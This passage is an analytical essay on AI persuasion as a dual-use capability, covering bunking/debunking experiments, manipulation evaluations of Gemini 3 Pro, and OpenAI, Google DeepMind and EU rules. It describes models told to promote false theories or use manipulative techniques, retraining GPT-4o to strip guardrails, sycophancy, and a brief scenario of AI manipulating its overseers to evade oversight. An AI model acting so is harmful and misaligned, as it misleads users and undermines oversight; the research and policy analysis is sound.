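Persuasion fits the idea of dual use least well on the seriousness of the harm. A modified smallpox virus could kill people regardless of what they decide, whereas a false argument usually does harm through what its listeners decide to do, and they can reject it, hear the other side or forget it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest requiring "a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm", and they count highly persuasive disinformation as a counterpart to research that makes a pathogen more harmful. However, experiments have shown that AI can persuade people, not that this causes large-scale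 harm, and the effects measured outside experiments have mostly been small. Fraud can seriously harm a single victim, but it would meet Miller's test only if it happened to many people.

Forge's requirement of a realistic threat is easier to meet, since political campaigns and foreign influence operations already use chatbots.

*Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* adds that it is not always clear how to prevent misuse without compromising the benefit. There is no known way, for example, to make smallpox research useful only to doctors. For persuasion on factual questions, a truth constraint partly solves this problem, because it weakened bunking much more than debunking. If developers could build such a constraint into a model so that operators could not remove it, they would prevent much of the misuse and keep most of the benefit.

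### Disagreement about which use is harmful

The same method of persuasion can help or harm, depending on the claim it targets. A chatbot that lowers someone's confidence in a conspiracy theory helps them if the theory is false but misleads them if it is true. If chatbots had existed in the summer of 1972, someone could have told one to debunk the theory, later proved true, that President Nixon's associates were behind the Watergate break-in. It could have cited official denials and the lack of proof, much as a chatbot debunking a false theory would today.

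The person giving the instructions may also be sincere. A believer in chemtrails who sets up a chatbot to promote the theory thinks they are informing the public. On many political questions, fact-checking cannot settle who is right because people disagree about values. If a chatbot persuades voters to support lower immigration, some people will call it civic education and others will call it propaganda.

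Forge acknowledges that any classification of dual use depends on a system of values. He assumes, for example, that developing any new weapon is a bad use, even when a friendly state does it for defence, and he defends that assumption in other work. This matters little in practice for pathogens, because almost everyone wants to prevent epidemics. But a regulator who had to identify harmful uses of persuasion would often have to take a side on the issue being argued about.

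Judging the method of persuasion instead of the conclusion would avoid some of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. People who disagree about immigration can still agree that a chatbot should not invent crime statistics or pretend to be a victim of crime. But a sincere and open argument can also lead people to a false belief, and it would not count as misuse if only the method were judged. The report adds that manipulation can be difficult to detect.

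### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

If nobody can agree on who should use a tool of persuasion, it matters more whether the tool favours the truth. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls a weapon symmetric if it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. His examples are violence, emotional rhetoric and documentaries. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. An asymmetric weapon works better for the side that is right. Alexander's example is logical debate, because in ideal conditions that side will have the stronger evidence.

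He argues that anyone who relies on symmetric weapons can only "win by coincidence", when their side happens to have the better speaker or film-maker. Such weapons give the truth no lasting advantage, but they still have some use because the other side will use them anyway.

AI persuasion can resemble logical debate because it works mainly by presenting facts and arguments, but Alexander's minimum conditions for a productive debate require more than that. Both people must want to be there, treat each other as roughly equal in intelligence, stick to the subject and accept that they might be the one who changes their mind. They should also be able to look things up. A conversation with a chatbot is private, polite and usually on topic, but a chatbot instructed to persuade argues for a fixed conclusion and often has far more information about the subject than the user, who rarely checks its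 claims before replying.

Without a truth constraint, AI persuasion is therefore about as effective at promoting false beliefs as true ones, at least for average changes in belief among undecided people. Costello and colleagues call its mechanism "truth-blind" from the listener's side, because people cannot check claims as they talk.

A truth constraint makes AI persuasion partly asymmetric, meaning that it favors true conclusions over false ones. Costello and colleagues explain why the asymmetry is incomplete by distinguishing local truth, the accuracy of each claim, from global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion. The constraint applies to local truth and only indirectly affects global truth, so a chatbot can still mislead people with a selection of true facts. The constraint also does little to settle disputes about values, and an operator can remove the asymmetry by leaving the constraint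 out.

Davis Kingsley warns, in a post cited in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, that an asymmetry can also favour the wrong side. Being free to lie could help that side, though the bunking experiments found no consistent advantage for falsehood either.

Alexander later raised a related doubt about reasoned debate in Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*. He suggests that on some questions the easy arguments favour the wrong answer and the hard ones favour the right answer, so more debate leads people away from the truth until they understand the subject very well. He thinks, for example, that paying members of Congress more would cost each taxpayer very little and pay for itself through better decisions. But an opponent can make the idea sound outrageous with one sentence about struggling single mothers. A chatbot could help with questions like this because it can explain a complicated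 argument as quickly as a simple one, though it would do the same for a complicated argument that was wrong.

### Whether the label covers too much

Rhetoric, printing and teaching can also spread both truth and falsehood. A printer can produce vaccination leaflets or antisemitic forgeries on the same press, and a teacher can use the same skills to explain evolution or deny it. If these are all dual use, we seem to learn nothing about AI persuasion by calling it dual use. Grinbaum and Adomaitis discuss the same difficulty with kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes, though hardly anyone would hold the manufacturer responsible.

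American biology policy offers a partial answer. It treats dual use research as a broad class and gives special oversight only to the part "of concern". Rhetoric and printing can therefore count as dual use in the broad sense without making the narrower class meaningless. It is harder to show that AI persuasion belongs in the narrower class and a gifted speaker does not. The usual reply is that the two differ in cost, scale and concentration of control.

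A conversation with an AI costs far less than one with a professional canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation, the median length in their first experiment, would cost about £33 in wages. Six AI replies of about 300 words each total fewer than 2,000 words, which cost a tiny fraction of that to generate.

Because AI persuasion is cheap, it can be used on a larger scale. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a shortage of human workers has historically limited disinformation, personalised coercion and scams. Printing and broadcasting also reach millions cheaply, but they send everyone the same message in public, where opponents can see it and reply. A chatbot can answer each person's doubts in private, so a critic may never learn what it told them. This advantage depends on people being willing to talk to the chatbot, and few voters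 have been.

The evidence is mixed on whether a few groups will control AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2025 study that powerful groups with privileged access to the best training methods could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. A company with a popular chatbot could also change how it argues with all its users at once, which no teacher or canvasser can do. But in the same study, the researchers made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. If many groups can do this, no single company will control AI persuasion, but safeguards on commercial models will also stop fewer people from misusing it.

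Wide availability is also a problem for the label. Forge argues that classifying something as dual use is pointless if nobody can control its supply. He also notes that one failure to control an object need not be permanent, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon stays known. The same distinction applies to persuasion, since a company can change or withdraw its own chatbot but cannot recall a published training method or a model that people have already downloaded.

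The reply therefore works against the comparison with rhetoric and teaching, because no speaker or teacher can hold millions of separate conversations. It is weaker against the comparison with printing and especially broadcasting, which already combine low cost per person, large audiences and, in many countries, a few powerful owners. AI adds the ability to argue with each person individually at that scale. This is a real difference, but it makes AI persuasion more like a new mass medium than a pathogen.

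The label is also more informative when applied to particular decisions than to persuasion in general. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) holds that a dual-use problem arises only if the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether someone may go ahead with a project. Answering a user's question about vaccines would not normally meet this condition, but training a model to be as persuasive as possible and then releasing it for anyone to download without a truth constraint plausibly would.

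## What laws and company policies regulate now

Some existing rules on AI persuasion cover a model's capacity to change beliefs in either direction. Others cover its default behavior, the methods it may use, or the purposes people may use it for. This difference matters for a chatbot that is good at debunking conspiracy theories. Rules about methods and purposes give no reason to restrict it, because it argues honestly and for a good purpose, but its operator could make it promote the same theories by changing one line of its system prompt.

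### OpenAI's changing position on capacity

In 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked risks in the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models. The others were cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI graded each risk on a scale from "low", meaning not yet a significant problem, to "critical".

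Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed persuasion. Since then, the company has tracked a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is an identifiable path by which advanced AI could cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
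- Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, without advanced AI.
- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but did not say which it fails. The last criterion is probably the hardest to meet. In the bunking experiments, corrections reversed new conspiracy beliefs within minutes, and most of the effect of political conversations faded within months. Measurement is also a problem, because a test can detect a 10-point change in belief, but nobody knows how many such changes would cause severe harm. The novelty criterion is easier to meet, since an outcome counts as new if AI makes it possible at a much lower cost.

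The definition of severe harm also matters, because one based only on deaths and enormous financial losses would exclude a case where a company's chatbot swung an election without causing either.

The 2025 version also introduced "research categories" for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks into this group but left persuasion out. However, the research category for long-range autonomy includes the ability to use social engineering as part of a longer attack. That category would therefore be relevant to a model that tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, though OpenAI would be studying the persuasion as part of a cyberattack.

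Fortune (2025) reported that Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators. It also reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change, the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models. His objection would also apply to persuasion if OpenAI tracked it again, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that differences in post-training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than a large increase in its size.

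In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework brings persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation", which it lists alongside cyberattacks, CBRN threats and loss of control. It describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples.

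OpenAI's policy sets out three tiers of capability for each of three other risks but none for manipulation. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm from those three risks. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and is still developing a way to assess it. It also argues that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

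This argument has some merit, because the harm an influence operation does depends on how many people it reaches and whether they pay attention, and testing the model alone cannot measure either. But monitoring begins only after people have started talking to the chatbot, and OpenAI can monitor only the systems it runs or has access to. A conversation that misleads someone with true statements may also be hard to recognise.

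OpenAI says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach, so a model's persuasiveness still cannot trigger the safeguards that apply to tracked capabilities. This may change, as Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. The reported reason was unrelated to persuasion; OpenAI's Astra model had come close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

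### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety policy. The policy, called the *Frontier Safety Framework*, is now at version 3.1 (2026). A model reaches the "critical capability level" for manipulation if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

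The policy works in stages:

1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, the company tests how close it is to the critical level. It sets an "alert threshold" below that level, to leave a margin for improvement before the next assessment.
2. If the model reaches the alert threshold, the company analyses the risk with internal and external experts and prepares a response.
3. If the model reaches the critical level, the company must develop safeguards and make a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must agree before the company releases the model.

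The company also recommends protecting the model from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, a standard it calls security level 2+. It considers more expensive protection unjustified because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and society to have ways to defend itself. Evidence that the effects of persuasion can fade and that corrections can work gives this view some support.

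Three features of the policy make it less strict than it appears. The company describes the manipulation level as exploratory and may change it substantially. The policy has a lower level for CBRN threats that covers significant but not severe harm, but no such level for manipulation. When the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether other public models have the same capability and weaker safeguards. Since researchers have made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, the company could use this comparison to justify releasing a very persuasive model.

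#### How the company tests it

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes harmful manipulation among the risks the company assesses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) later gave the method and fuller results for the same model. The researchers ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

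Participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model for at least five rounds or read a set of information cards. In the system prompt, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal of winning the participant over to one side. In one version, they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they did not mention such techniques and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants rated their belief again and could act on it, first by committing in principle and then by committing money.

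The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments measure how much more a conversation changes beliefs than biased reading material does. A model that was only as persuasive as the cards would appear to have no effect. This comparison makes sense for a policy concerned with the harm that AI adds, but it understates the total change in belief that the model causes.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour in the experiments. The results differed between topics and between countries, so a reassuring result among British voters may not hold for Indian investors. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques (propensity) separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed (efficacy). More frequent manipulation did not consistently go with larger changes.

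Efficacy is close to persuasive capacity, and the test can detect it in a model that is honest by default because the researchers choose the model's goal. Propensity matches default disposition less closely, because the model had a hidden goal even in the version without manipulative instructions. The experiment therefore does not show how Gemini treats a user's beliefs when nobody has asked it to change them.

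An experiment of this kind also cannot show by itself that a model has reached the critical level, which depends on severe harm as well as on changed beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing participants real harm would be unethical. Someone at the company must therefore judge what a given change in an experiment would mean in the real world, and that judgement could matter more than the measurement.

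### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A code of practice describes one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply in other ways, the duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

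The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, requires every signatory to assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting".

The code's definition is broader than OpenAI's. It mentions beliefs as well as behaviour, and it covers an attempt to influence a few important people, while OpenAI's examples are all campaigns aimed at the public. Since the code lists persuasion separately from deception, a campaign might count even if it used no false statements. That would depend on whether a one-sided selection of true facts "distorts" beliefs, which is debatable.

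#### What signatories must do

For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

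The rules on testing require a company to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, using methods such as rewriting prompts and further training. Testing only the model's default behavior would not be enough. The bunking experiments with standard GPT-4o required only a rewritten system prompt, so a competent test of persuasion should include that method.

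The code also requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. FAR.AI had to retrain GPT-4o through a commercial service to study how it would argue without guardrails. With the access the code requires, outside researchers could measure how persuasive a model can be without first getting past its safety training.

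OpenAI's public policy does not appear to meet the code's requirement for measurable tiers. The code lets companies use other criteria when tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four named risks. However, OpenAI describes its public document as a summary, and the full version, which signatories must give the EU's AI Office, might contain tiers.

The size threshold creates another gap. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. A size threshold makes sense for risks that only the largest models create, but persuasive capacity depends less on size. Someone who trained a small open-weight model to be highly persuasive would probably have no duties under this part of the law.

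### Rules about default disposition

Companies' own policies contain the most detailed rules on how a chatbot should treat its users' beliefs. OpenAI, for example, has its Model Spec and has promised to keep its own products objective, though the promise does not cover other businesses that build on its models.

Under the European code, a signatory must give the AI Office a report when it puts a model on the market. The report must describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse, and it must include the system prompt. Officials can then compare the company's intentions with the model's behaviour, but the code does not oblige the company to choose honest defaults.

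It is less certain that the code covers sycophancy. The European Commission lists tendencies that can make a model risky, including tendencies to manipulate, deceive or produce misinformation. The list does not include a tendency to agree with users, but it is not meant to be complete. When companies look for risks beyond the four named ones, they must consider public mental health and "radicalising, or false content". On this basis, a company could decide that sycophantic entrenchment is a risk to society as a whole, or that it is not.

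The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model's behaviour through further training, which the code gives as an example of a reason to revise the report. But a company must revise the report only if the change seriously weakens its case that the model's risks are acceptable. If OpenAI had never identified sycophancy as a risk, its case would not have mentioned it, and the update might have gone ahead without a new assessment.

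After a model's release, the code's rules on serious incidents could apply to sycophancy even if the company had not foreseen the risk. A signatory must report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within 10 days. It must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm.

This lower standard matters for delusions because doctors have rarely been able to tell whether a chatbot caused an illness, worsened it or had no effect on it. Reports could help show how common these cases are, provided that companies hear about them. The rule is much less useful for ordinary false beliefs, because someone who becomes more certain about chemtrails after a month of conversations with a chatbot that agrees with them has no injury that anyone would report.

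### Rules about methods

A rule about persuasion methods has to separate manipulation from acceptable persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence.

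They also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide for themselves. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them.

Under the EU AI Act, whether manipulation is illegal depends mainly on its outcome. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Inventing a laboratory report to win an argument about chemtrails is manipulation by the researchers' definition, but it might not break the law if the listener only ends up with a false belief about aircraft. An invented report that persuaded someone to stop taking medicine would be more likely to break the law.

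The harm condition keeps the ban from covering every dishonest advert, but it also makes the law harder to apply before anyone has been hurt. A developer can count manipulative techniques in a model's replies before release, but the harm depends on who talks to the model and what they do afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both. They found that the two do not reliably go together, so neither measure can replace the other, and a model that uses few manipulative techniques could still change many minds.

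A strict rule about methods would also affect debunking. In most of the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the chatbot argued with accurate facts, but nobody told participants that it was trying to change their minds, so it did not meet the requirement that rational persuasion be open about its goals. Disclosing the aim would probably do little to weaken debunking, since telling participants about it made no clear difference to how much their belief fell.

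An honesty rule would do more against bunking, as the truth constraint did. But it is debatable whether a misleading selection of true statements misrepresents information or only presents one side, as advocates usually do.

### Rules about uses

When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a capability, it said it would rely partly on its usage rules, which prohibit using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. The company also investigates misuse such as covert influence operations.

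A rule of this kind applies equally to campaigns that spread accurate information and campaigns that spread lies, so OpenAI does not have to judge political claims. The drawback is that the truth of the claim is often what matters. A party that used ChatGPT's underlying model to debunk rumours of election fraud might break the rule, while a chemtrails enthusiast who used it to convince people that aircraft spray chemicals might not, because that is not obviously campaigning or lobbying.

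A company can also enforce its policies only against customers it can identify and cut off. A campaign could switch to an open-weight model and run it on its own computers.

OpenAI also supports work on provenance (recording where content came from) and has backed bills in Florida and California that apply it to AI content. Such measures could help people recognise a fabricated video, but they are unlikely to do much about persuasive chatbots. Participants in nearly all the conspiracy experiments knew they were talking to an AI and changed their minds anyway. Explicit warnings about sycophancy did not clearly reduce a chatbot's influence either.

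### A debunking chatbot that changes sides

Suppose a health charity builds a chatbot on a leading commercial model and instructs it to argue against false claims about vaccines. It works well for a year. Then someone takes over the charity's account and changes the system prompt so that the chatbot argues for the false claims and is allowed to invent evidence. The table shows whether each rule would apply, assuming the company in question made the model.

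| Rule | Target | Before the model's release | After the prompt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capacity | No, because OpenAI does not track persuasion | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Capacity and use | In principle, but without published tiers | Only if monitoring detects the misuse |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Capacity | Yes, with safeguards if the model reaches the critical level | No new assessment |
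| The European Commission's code of practice | Mainly capacity | Yes, including tests with hostile prompts | Only if the company learns of serious harm or a material change in risk |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Method and outcome | No | Yes, if it uses a prohibited technique and significant harm is likely |
| OpenAI's ban on campaigning and lobbying | Use | No | Probably not |

While the chatbot is still arguing for the truth, only the rules about what a model is capable of can apply. Google DeepMind's tests and the European code both require the company to consider what the model could do under different instructions. If the tests were good, the company would know before release how persuasive the model would be if its prompt were reversed to argue against the truth, though it might still decide that the risk was acceptable.

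Changing the prompt would not trigger any of these tests. Google DeepMind reassesses a model when its capabilities have grown, and editing the prompt does not change them. The European code requires a company to revise its report if the way people use a model changes materially, but one customer's chatbot would hardly be a material change for a model with millions of users.

If OpenAI instead changed the system prompt of its own popular chatbot, it would be altering a text that the European code requires it to give to the AI Office. If the change undermined its case that the model was safe, it would have to complete a new assessment before putting the change on the market. It would also be breaking its promise about objectivity. The law and the company's own rules therefore protect users more against a developer that turns its chatbot against them than against a customer who does the same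 on a smaller scale.

The model's training might be the best protection for the charity's users. A model that resisted such instructions as strongly as GPT-5.2 did in the bunking experiments might keep debunking the vaccine claims despite the new prompt. But the other three newer models in those experiments largely complied. The European code lists training a model to refuse as one possible safeguard and leaves the choice to the company.

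If the charity had instead downloaded an open-weight model, the developer could not have seen the new prompt or withdrawn the model, and whoever changed the prompt could also have removed the guardrails. The developer could have limited the model's persuasive capacity only before publishing it.

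## The case for governing persuasive power whatever its current direction

In the example of the health charity, the only rules that could apply while the chatbot was still telling the truth were those about what its model was capable of. This is the practical case for governing persuasive capacity itself. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, take a similar view, calling AI persuasion a dual-use capability whose effects depend on how people design, deploy and govern it. The full argument has five premises:

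1. How far a system can move beliefs is largely independent of which way it moves them.
2. Whoever controls the system prompt or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can reverse the direction cheaply and without outsiders noticing.
3. People talking to the system cannot tell from the conversation that it is misleading them.
4. Misleading people in this way on a large scale would do grave harm.
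5. Governments or companies can restrict persuasive capacity at an acceptable cost.

If all five claims are true, a chatbot's current good behaviour is a poor reason to leave its persuasive capacity ungoverned. But the evidence is much stronger for some claims than for others, and some measures can be justified without all five.

### Whether capacity and direction are separate

The bunking experiments are the best evidence that AI persuasion can either weaken or entrench beliefs, since Claude, Gemini and Grok raised or lowered belief as instructed. GPT-5.2 was the exception. It mostly argued against the theories that researchers told it to promote, so training can apparently tie a model's persuasive power to what the model treats as true. If every developer did this reliably, regulators could check the training and ignore the persuasive power itself.

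GPT-5.2's refusals do not mean that it lacks persuasive power. Undecided people it was supposed to convince of a theory ended up believing the theory 14 points less on average. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports a test in which six models tried to reverse attitudes. GPT-5.2 succeeded 82.6% of the time, although its average effect was the smallest, about half that of Gemini 3 Pro. This test is weaker evidence, because the report counts changing other AI models' opinions as persuasion.

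The link between training and truth can also fail. Someone can retrain a model to remove its guardrails, as Kowal and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Or, if the model is wrong about what is true, training it to resist contrary instructions would make it keep arguing for the error. Costello and colleagues conclude that current safeguards do not favour the truth by default and that developers must design them to do so. The premise therefore holds for most models, and any exception lasts only as long as the developer maintains it.

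### How easily someone can reverse the direction unnoticed

Reversing the direction of a chatbot's persuasion can take only a few words in a system prompt. Costello and colleagues expect that if the designers of search engines, tutors or companion chatbots told their models to mislead people, the models would comply and probably succeed.

Whether the change stays hidden depends on what records exist and who can see them. Suppose a law required large AI services to keep a dated copy of every system prompt and a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which is a short code that changes whenever the weights do. An auditor could then see when a company edited the prompt and what it changed. The fingerprint would show that the company had altered the model but not how this affected its behaviour, so the auditor would also have to test the model. The records would not need to include users'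 private conversations.

Behavioural tests can easily miss a narrow change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users ask about 10,000 topics and an auditor tests 200 of them. If the company reverses the direction of the chatbot's persuasion on one random topic, the tests have a 2% chance of including it. If it reverses the direction on every topic for a random 1% of accounts, an auditor with 100 test accounts has a 63% chance of seeing the change. A company that selected users by age or location might avoid the test accounts. Auditors would detect this targeting more reliably from prompt records, if the company kept them honestly.

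Auditors also need a legal right of access. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) draws this lesson from social media. Belli co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017, when platforms had begun to let outside researchers see internal data. American law did not guarantee this access, so companies could withdraw it at any time, and a company that is secretly misleading its users has the most reason to withdraw it.

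Even good audits would not cover models that people run on their own computers. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects political actors to shape attitudes by generating large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information. He concludes from his research on AI propaganda that they would prefer open models run locally, because a company that hosts a model can too easily detect or disrupt them. But they would still have to find an audience, which the owner of a popular chatbot already has. Audits would therefore work best on the services that could reach the most people if their persuasion changed direction.

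### What listeners can notice and undo

People talking to a chatbot can tell very little about whether it is misleading them. In the bunking experiments, participants could not check claims during the conversation, and they rated the misleading chatbot more highly. In another experiment, warnings about sycophancy reduced trust in a chatbot without clearly reducing its influence.

The best reason for optimism is that corrections have worked, but someone has to discover a deception before anyone can correct it. In ordinary use, the person who wrote the prompt may be the only one who knows about it, and has no reason to tell anyone.

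Participants' reluctance to post in favour of conspiracy theories offers a different kind of protection, since it keeps a false belief from spreading but does not help the person who holds it. Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking could have the upper hand if chatbots on both sides competed, but someone would have to run the debunking chatbot.

Software might help listeners too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in chatbots' replies. Such a tool could flag an appeal to fear that a reader had missed, but it would find less to flag in a calm, well-sourced reply that omitted the opposing evidence. Users could also ask another company's chatbot the same question, since neither company can secretly change both chatbots. But people rarely seek a second opinion unless something makes them suspicious, and a skilfully misleading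 reply doesn't arouse suspicion.

### Whether the harm would be grave

The weakest premise in this case is that persuasive AI will have large effects. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit both the good and the harm that persuasive AI can do.

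Simon cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that a campaign using AI would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 using traditional methods. With $10 million, a campaign could persuade roughly 130,000 to 210,000 people instead of 100,000. That would be a useful advantage, but not a new kind of power. Newer models are more persuasive than those in the estimate, but a better model does not reduce the cost of getting a voter's attention.

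Hinds and colleagues think the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than from how persuasive each message is. A network of fake accounts can make an opinion look popular even if none of its posts would convince anyone. If Hinds and colleagues are right, the harm could be serious, but limiting models' persuasive capacity would do little to prevent it.

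The size of the harm also depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that researchers should compare sycophantic AI with whatever it replaces, which for the average person is probably not Reddit or a chatbot told to condemn them. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that starts promoting conspiracy theories does little extra harm to someone who would otherwise have watched videos promoting them, but much more to someone who would otherwise have consulted an encyclopedia. If chatbots gradually replace people's most reliable sources, such a change will become more harmful even if the model is no more persuasive. Evidence from 2026 could therefore understate the future risk by an unknown amount.

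AI persuasion can cause some harms by influencing only a few people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses scenarios in which AI systems use manipulation to evade oversight, which might mean persuading only the people in charge of them. Elections and surveys would not reveal this risk, so we can infer little about it from weak evidence of mass persuasion.

### What it would cost to limit persuasion

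Explaining something to people can also persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot told only to inform people weakened conspiracy beliefs as much as one told to persuade them. A limit on how far a model may change beliefs could therefore rule out a clear explanation of vaccine safety along with a misleading case against vaccines.

People also ask for persuasion in areas such as educational coaching and weight management, as El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Someone trying to stop smoking may want a chatbot that is as persuasive as possible.

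The drawbacks of limiting persuasion depend on how regulators do it. They could restrict the length of replies, since the AI lost its lead over elite debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. But halving the length of replies did not make debunking less effective, so the limit would have to be severe. A limit that severe would make chatbots much less useful to people who wanted a detailed answer.

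Skladany (2025), in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, proposes banning training data that teaches models about human weaknesses. This would make most sense if AI persuaded people mainly by exploiting those weaknesses. But facts seem to account for most of AI's persuasive effect, at least in short conversations, and personal details add little. The ban might leave most persuasive capacity intact while removing knowledge of psychology that a model needs to help a distressed user.

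A restriction that sacrifices fewer benefits would stop developers from optimising models for persuasion, for example by training them to select the replies most likely to change someone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training made small models considerably more persuasive and slightly less accurate. A model does not need this training to explain things well. A health agency would lose a possible way to improve its debunking chatbot, but could still use an ordinary model, which is already good at debunking. The premise that regulation would sacrifice few benefits is therefore plausible for this restriction but doubtful for a general limit on persuasiveness.

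### Other things regulators could target

#### Truthfulness

A rule requiring truthfulness would target false claims and leave a model free to explain. The truth constraint greatly weakened bunking and had little effect on debunking, which is good evidence for this approach. Regulators could check factual claims without deciding which side of a political argument should win.

The main gap is the misleading use of true statements. Costello and colleagues warn that automated monitors for AI deception may have as much trouble catching this as fact-checkers do. A stricter rule could require a fair summary of all the evidence, but someone would have to decide what was fair, and giving equal space to both sides of a settled question would also mislead people.

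#### Manipulation

Another proposal is to ban manipulation and leave rational persuasion alone. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Rational persuasion offers people reasons they can evaluate, and Susser and colleagues consider it almost always acceptable.

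They illustrate the difference with two attempts to improve people's diets. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it helps shoppers make a more informed choice. Placing healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria may be manipulative, because it is meant to influence people without their noticing. On their account, the placement might still be justified if the benefit outweighed the harm, so manipulation toward a good end is not automatically wrong.

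El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation much as Akbulut and colleagues do, without requiring it to be covert. They give two practical reasons for focusing on the process of persuasion. People agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than they do on which outcomes are harmful, and developers can address a model's methods more easily than its effects.

But El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same conversation. Their list of persuasive techniques also includes cherry-picking. A ban on cherry-picking could prohibit misleading selections of true facts, but it would also prohibit much ordinary advocacy.

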